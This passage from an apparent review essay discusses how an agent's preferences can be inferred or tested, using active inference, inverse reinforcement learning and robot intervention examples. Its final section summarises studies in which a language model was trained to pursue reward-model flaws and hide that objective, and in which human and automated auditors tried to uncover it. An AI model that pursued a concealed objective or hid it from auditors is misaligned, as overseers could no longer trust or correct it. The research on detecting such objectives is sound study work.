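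The results in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* are less reassuring. Its simulated agents repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payouts or asked for a hint about which was better. Their true policy precision was 2 when payouts changed often and 4 when they were stable. In the run that the paper reports in detail, the fit gave 5 for both, on all five ways of dividing the data. The search tried only 1, 2.5 and 5, so it could not have returned either true value, but 2.5 would have been much closer to 2. On a log scale, the fitted bias towards asking for hints was also twice as strong as the true one in both situations.

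Despite these errors, the right type of model still predicted choices left out of the fitting far better than two simpler models, so good predictions do not guarantee correct parameters. The fitting procedure also started with the agents' A, B and initial beliefs and did not estimate C, so an outside observer's task would be harder. In another of the study's tests, the agents' precision varied with their uncertainty, but a model with constant precision scored better.

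This problem also occurs outside active inference. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports a recovery test with 1,000 simulated agents and three scaling factors. The correlations between true and recovered values were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04, so one of the three factors could hardly be inferred from behaviour.

Some models estimate several of the relevant quantities at once. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) uses separate parameters for how much a person favours reward over information, how much they rely on habit, and how much reward they initially expect. Mehta and colleagues use a task with unpleasant pictures and measure aversion in points, so they don't need an absolute scale for preferences.

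Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has produced more general results. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

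*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more hopeful result for agents that choose better actions more often but with some randomness, much as softmax does. If such an agent pursues the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. This supports moving the robot between layouts, but the proof assumes that both the observer and the agent know how each environment works.

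In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct. They estimate the agent's rewards together with its beliefs about what its actions do. They start from a prior about how accurate those beliefs are, so the estimated rewards depend partly on how well informed they assume the agent to be.

### Testing an agent whose model is open

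An engineer who can open the robot's model can read C directly, but still has to find out whether C controls what the robot does. In this example, four robots go left because the charger was there for months. Someone has moved it to the right-hand end, and none of them has noticed. The engineer can either show each robot where the charger is now, or leave its beliefs alone and swap the two numbers in C. The table gives the chance of going left, with γ at 1.

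| Robot | Before any test | Shown the charger's new place | C swapped instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a C that favours charging | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, with a habit prior of 0.95 for left | 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Plans with a C that favours being at the left-hand end | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Uses a neural network that learned to go left | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Correcting the robot's belief distinguishes a robot that wants to charge from one that wants to be on the left. Changing C distinguishes both from a network that ignores C. The size of the change also matters, because the robot with the habit responds to both tests, and an engineer who checked only whether its behaviour changed might conclude that C was in control. Without a habit, the formula predicts 10 per cent, so 68 per cent is a clear sign that something else is influencing the choice.

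Swapping the numbers in C is the most direct form of the devaluation that revealed the simulated rats' habits. If an agent learns C from experience, the engineer could instead devalue the outcome, for example by making the charger damage the battery. This would also test whether the agent revises its preferences when it should.

Moving the agent to a new environment can reveal goals that the engineer never thought of, provided the agent can still get around there. The engineer should also run each test on a fresh copy of the agent, because an agent that learns from every trip may have different habits and beliefs by the tenth.

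*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment, in which an agent looks for food and water on a six-by-six grid and dies if its hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen becomes too severe. Drinking puts it under water, where its oxygen runs down. In one version, C changes with the agent's needs, so water becomes more desirable as the agent gets thirstier. In another, C stays fixed, and the agent gets more reliable signals about its most urgent need and less reliable signals about the others.

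Across eleven layouts, the agent survived for an average of 56 per cent of each episode with neither changing preferences nor better signals, 67 per cent with changing preferences alone, 83 per cent with better signals alone and 94 per cent with both. The improvement from changing preferences alone was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. An observer couldn't tell from survival figures which change an agent had, but measurements of its beliefs and body were more helpful. Better signals made the agent's beliefs about its body more certain, while changing preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. In 72 further layouts, however, each change also affected the measurements associated with the other, so these measurements don't separate the two changes cleanly.

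As with the simulated bacterium, the preferences also affected what the agent learned. An agent with changing preferences experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and its learned model was worse overall but slightly better for those states. An engineer who edits C and then lets the agent keep learning will therefore soon be testing an agent whose beliefs have changed as well as its preferences.

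The experiment is a limited comparison of preference with precision. The signals intervention changed both the body's signals and the agent's model of them. The preference intervention couldn't target oxygen directly, because no tile supplies it. Grimbly and colleagues predicted from a pattern in their first results that changing preferences would help most in difficult layouts, but the average effect in 24 new difficult layouts was close to zero.

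The transparency claims are about what a reader can predict, so the best test would ask readers to make predictions. Researchers could give some readers C and a plan of the building, others the whole model, and others only a record of the agent's past choices. Each reader would estimate how likely the agent was to take each route in a layout it had not seen before. The penalty would be −ln of the probability the reader gave to the route the agent took.

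At the original fork, an auditor who used C but left out the information gain would expect the robot to go left 55 per cent of the time, when it does so 38 per cent of the time. This auditor's average penalty would be 0.72 nats, slightly worse than the 0.69 from giving both corridors even odds. An auditor with the whole model would score 0.67. If the robot already knew that the new charger was dead, C and the plan would be enough to predict its choice as well as possible. A fair test would need both layouts where information gain affects the robot's choice and layouts where it doesn't.

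### Audits of language models with hidden objectives

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a contest of this sort on a language model, which has no C to read. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are networks that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about supposed flaws in these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it not to reveal its objective.

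Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, looked for interpretable patterns in the network's activity and tried prompts designed to draw out answers the model tended to withhold. With only four teams, we can't tell how much the weights helped and how much the data did. A goal that arose by accident might also leave fewer clues in the training data than one researchers planted there.

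Automated auditors have had less success. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

These audits could measure success because the organisers knew the answer. The same approach would suit active inference agents. Organisers could give every robot an ordinary preference for charging, then give some a strong habit, others a mistaken belief about their actions, and a few a small network that overrides the planner. Auditors would have to predict where each robot would go after the charger moved. With two corridors and access to the whole model, they should get nearly all the predictions right. It is much harder to guess how they would do with an agent like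 Kwon and colleagues' car, whose preferences cover 64 unnamed numbers.
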